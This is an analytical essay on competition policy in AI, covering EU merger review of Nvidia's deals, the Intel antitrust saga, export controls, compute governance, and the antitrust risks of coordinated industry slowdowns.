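The European Commission may not be able to review the Hugging Face purchase in the ordinary way. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have yearly sales of more than €250 million in the EU. Hugging Face's total revenue is $150 million, about €130 million, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). Under an alternative test, two companies must each have €100 million of EU sales, among other conditions, so Hugging Face would need to make more than three-quarters of its sales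 in the EU. Both tests rely on revenue, which is a poor measure of the importance of a platform that people can mostly use for free.

A national authority can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission, as Italy did when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. Run:ai had almost no revenue, but Italy has a "call-in" power to examine small deals that may harm competition. The Commission accepted the case on 31 October 2024 and approved the purchase without conditions on 20 December, according to its statement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces.

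Nvidia sued the Commission anyway for investigating the Run:ai deal. The EU's highest court had ruled that September, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to examine the deal itself. Italy had that power, but Nvidia argues that it is too loosely defined and discretionary, according to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that Run:ai was the first referral the Commission accepted after the Illumina judgment.

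The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026). The court is due to rule on 16 December 2026, 23 months after Nvidia sued. The ruling can't affect the Run:ai purchase, which the Commission has already approved, but it could decide whether Italy can refer Hugging Face to the Commission in the same way.

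If Nvidia wins, the Commission might be able to take the Hugging Face case only from a country whose ordinary merger rules cover it. France's rules became less likely to cover it in September, when France raised its threshold. At least two of the companies must now each have French sales of €80 million, up from €50 million. The Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) estimates that 20 to 30 per cent of the deals companies previously had to report in France now fall below the thresholds. Authorities can still investigate a dominant company's small purchase afterwards as an abuse of its position, but by then they may have to separate companies that have already merged.

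If the Commission does get the case, a recent judgment would help it. In 2023 the Commission stopped the hotel-booking company Booking from buying Etraveli, which sells flights. Booking was not dominant in flights, but the Commission thought selling them would strengthen its dominance in hotels. The General Court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds First-Ever “Ecosystem” Merger Prohibition*. The Commission could similarly argue that Hugging Face would strengthen Nvidia's dominance in chips. However, the court relied on specific features of the hotel market, and Booking may appeal.

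### Twenty-one years of the Intel case

The EU's case against Intel is a useful comparison because it also concerned a dominant chip company. The Commission opened its investigation in 2004 after complaints from AMD. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving rebates to computer makers and a retailer for selling only machines with Intel processors, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*. The Commission also found that Intel had imposed "naked restrictions", which limited the sale of computers with AMD's chips.

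The General Court upheld the decision on appeal, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court then annulled the part about rebates in 2022. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the rest in 2023, and the General Court cut it to €237 million in December 2025, according to LexBlog. The reduced fine was 22 per cent of the original and came 18 years after the conduct had ended.

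The European Commission ordered Intel to stop the disputed conduct in 2009, so its decision could have an effect before the appeals ended. Google changed its European licences for Android a few months after the Commission fined it in 2018, but it challenged the decision for eight years, until the EU's top court confirmed a fine of €4.1 billion, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. Nvidia's reported pause of some financing deals over antitrust fears suggests that an investigation can also change behaviour before any decision.

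Still, the Commission took five years to reach its first decision on Intel. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 119-fold in that time. Intel eventually lost much of its lead, mainly because AMD designed better processors and TSMC made them while Intel's own factories fell behind. The fine probably contributed little.

France's investigation of Nvidia is further along than the Hugging Face inquiries. In July 2026 the country's competition authority said the investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A ruling against Nvidia would show that an authority can at least reach a first decision while the company is still dominant.

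### What intervention might gain or lose

The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that market power in AI "leads to a double harm". According to Bologa's summary of their work, it lowers wages for the workers AI displaces and raises the price of AI, and it also limits entry and variety.

AI can displace workers even when a monopolist keeps most of the savings. In a hypothetical case, an employer pays people $100 to do a job that AI could do at a cost of $20. With strong competition, AI might sell for close to $20, and the employer could use the savings of almost $80 to cut prices or hire people for other work. A monopolist could charge $95. The workers would still lose their jobs, but the employer would save only $5. If the monopolist charged more than $100, the workers would keep their jobs, so market power can also slow displacement.

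One argument against intervention is that breaking up an AI developer can duplicate development costs. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on development and has 100 million customers, that comes to $200 per customer a year. Splitting it into four companies that each did the same work would raise the figure to $800, so competition would have to save each customer more than $600 a year to offset the increase. Separating a cloud business from a model developer wouldn't cause the same duplication, because only one of the two companies would train models.

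Opponents can also point out that new competitors are already succeeding. Anthropic took the lead from much larger companies, and Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. That is a good argument against breaking up a model developer today, but it is much weaker for chips, where Nvidia still sells most of the computing power. The argument about scale doesn't justify the Hugging Face purchase either, since Nvidia can spread the cost of designing a chip over many customers without owning the site where they find models.

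### Public computers and rules on access

A government can give researchers computing power without taking any from the leading companies. The public machines it has built so far are small by comparison:

| Machine or company | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | 5,400 H100-equivalents |
| JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany | 24,000 H100-equivalents |
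| IndiaAI, a subsidised national programme (late 2025) | 38,000 chips of several kinds |
| One of the EU's planned AI gigafactories | 100,000 advanced chips |
| Colossus 1, a single SpaceXAI data centre | 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| OpenAI's use (end of 2025) | 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
| Google's ownership (end of 2025) | 5 million H100-equivalents |

Europe's JUPITER supercomputer has about 0.5% of Google's AI computing power. In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five AI gigafactories with 100,000 chips each. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, all five gigafactories together would roughly match the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic will probably have several times as much by the time the gigafactories open.

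Public supercomputers could do more against path lock-in, since a test of a new design doesn't have to match the largest commercial model. A team with all of JUPITER could repeat the training of the original GPT-4 in about a month, assuming that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed and that outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are right. But JUPITER serves scientists in many fields, so its operators would have to turn away a lot of their work.

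Access rules let companies keep their computing hardware but limit how they treat customers. Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through prices, bundling or preferential access to computing power. A regulator could require the company to offer outside developers the same terms it gives its own AI laboratory. This would be hard to enforce at a company like Google, because its laboratory doesn't pay a market price for chips.

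The EU's Data Act, a more modest rule of this kind, bars cloud companies from charging customers for switching to another provider, starting in January 2027. This will help businesses whose main obstacle is the fee for moving their data. But a developer that switches may still have to rewrite programs made for one kind of chip, and the Act does not by itself release a developer from a commitment to spend $3 billion with one cloud company.

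### How export controls help and hurt a rival

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce and formally replaced in November 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in Singapore and other countries. Head Topics reports that the replacement rules require licences for five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

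The government also relaxed some controls during that time, approving the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If every approved chip had been as powerful as an H100 and had reached its buyer, their stock would have nearly doubled in six months. The actual increase was probably smaller, since approval doesn't guarantee a sale.

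Chip restrictions hold back Chinese developers by limiting how many chips they can get and by preventing Chinese factories from buying the machines needed to make the best chips efficiently. But they also give Huawei customers it might not have won against Nvidia. Those customers fund Huawei's next chip, report faults and write software for its chips.

Arthur's model of competing technologies shows why lifting the controls might not reverse this. In the earlier example, if a government banned technology A until B was 21 adoptions ahead, even buyers who preferred A would keep choosing B after the ban ended. The United States has changed its chip rules repeatedly in four years, but it can't easily remove the factories and skills that China has developed in response.

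Export controls have mixed effects on concentration. They help American developers stay ahead of their Chinese competitors, which makes a single American leader more likely. In the long run, however, they may make it less likely that one company supplies the whole world with chips.

### Why a few companies are easier to oversee

A competition authority usually wants more companies in a market, while a safety regulator may find it easier to supervise a few. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why chips are convenient to regulate. Large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can deny chips to particular buyers, officials can count the chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy in secret.

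An agreement to slow down is also easier to keep with fewer participants. If each developer had an independent 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would be about 77 per cent with five developers and 8 per cent with 50.

Oversight of chips gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to develop today and the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. Regulators might have to watch many more data centres, including ones that do ordinary work. Sastry and co-authors also warn that control over compute could itself concentrate power, and they recommend safeguards such as leaving small-scale uses alone.

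Safety and competition conflict less in the chip supply chain than among developers. As long as TSMC makes nearly all of the best processors, a government could track them whether they went to five developers or fifty. But with fifty developers, it would have to test more models and deal with more companies that might break the rules.

### One Western project or several

The most extreme way to make AI easier to oversee would be to merge the leading developers into one government-backed project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They lean against it, mainly because of the concentration of power.

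A merger would stop the Western developers from racing each other. It might also increase their lead over China, which would give them more time for safety work. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. But a merged project could lose the benefits of competition and become slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by racing harder.

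The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer sites to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target, and one successful theft could give a rival everything the project had developed. A government could instead impose the same security rules on several companies.

Hadshar and Davidson think the danger of a single project concentrating power is clearer. Customers and officials can compare systems when there are several developers, and employees who object to one company's conduct can move to another. A single project would remove most of those checks. Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on good safeguards for either arrangement rather than trying to bring about a single project.

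Another reason to prefer several projects for now is that this choice is easier to reverse. A government could merge five companies later if it had to, but splitting up a single project would require the consent of officials who might benefit from keeping it.

### What competitors may agree

Developers could also try to slow down together without merging. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

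The second step could break competition law. If carmakers agreed to sell fewer cars, a court would treat this as a plan to raise prices. An agreement to delay better AI models might look similar, even if the companies' motive was safety. American courts would probably distinguish between these steps:

| Step | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Lawful |
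| Rivals jointly ask Congress to limit training | Generally protected as a request to government |
| Rivals share findings about dangerous behaviour | Usually acceptable if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Rivals adopt a common safety test | Courts would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition |
| Rivals agree on release dates or limits on compute | High risk of being illegal |

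A 1978 Supreme Court case makes the last step look especially risky. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could try to show that a narrow agreement about testing improved their products, but they probably couldn't defend a general slowdown by arguing that competition was dangerous. EU law is somewhat more flexible and can allow a restrictive agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and substantial competition remains.

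Governments can remove much of this legal risk by supervising the agreement or setting the limit themselves. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI would need clear rules on what the companies could discuss, or they might use the meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

The form of a slowdown also affects who benefits from it. Suppose a leader has 2 million chips and a follower has 1 million. If a rule let every developer increase its stock by at most 50 per cent a year, the leader could keep twice as many chips as the follower indefinitely. If the rule instead capped every developer at 3 million chips, a follower growing at 50 per cent a year would reach the cap in less than three years, and the leader would lose its advantage in compute.
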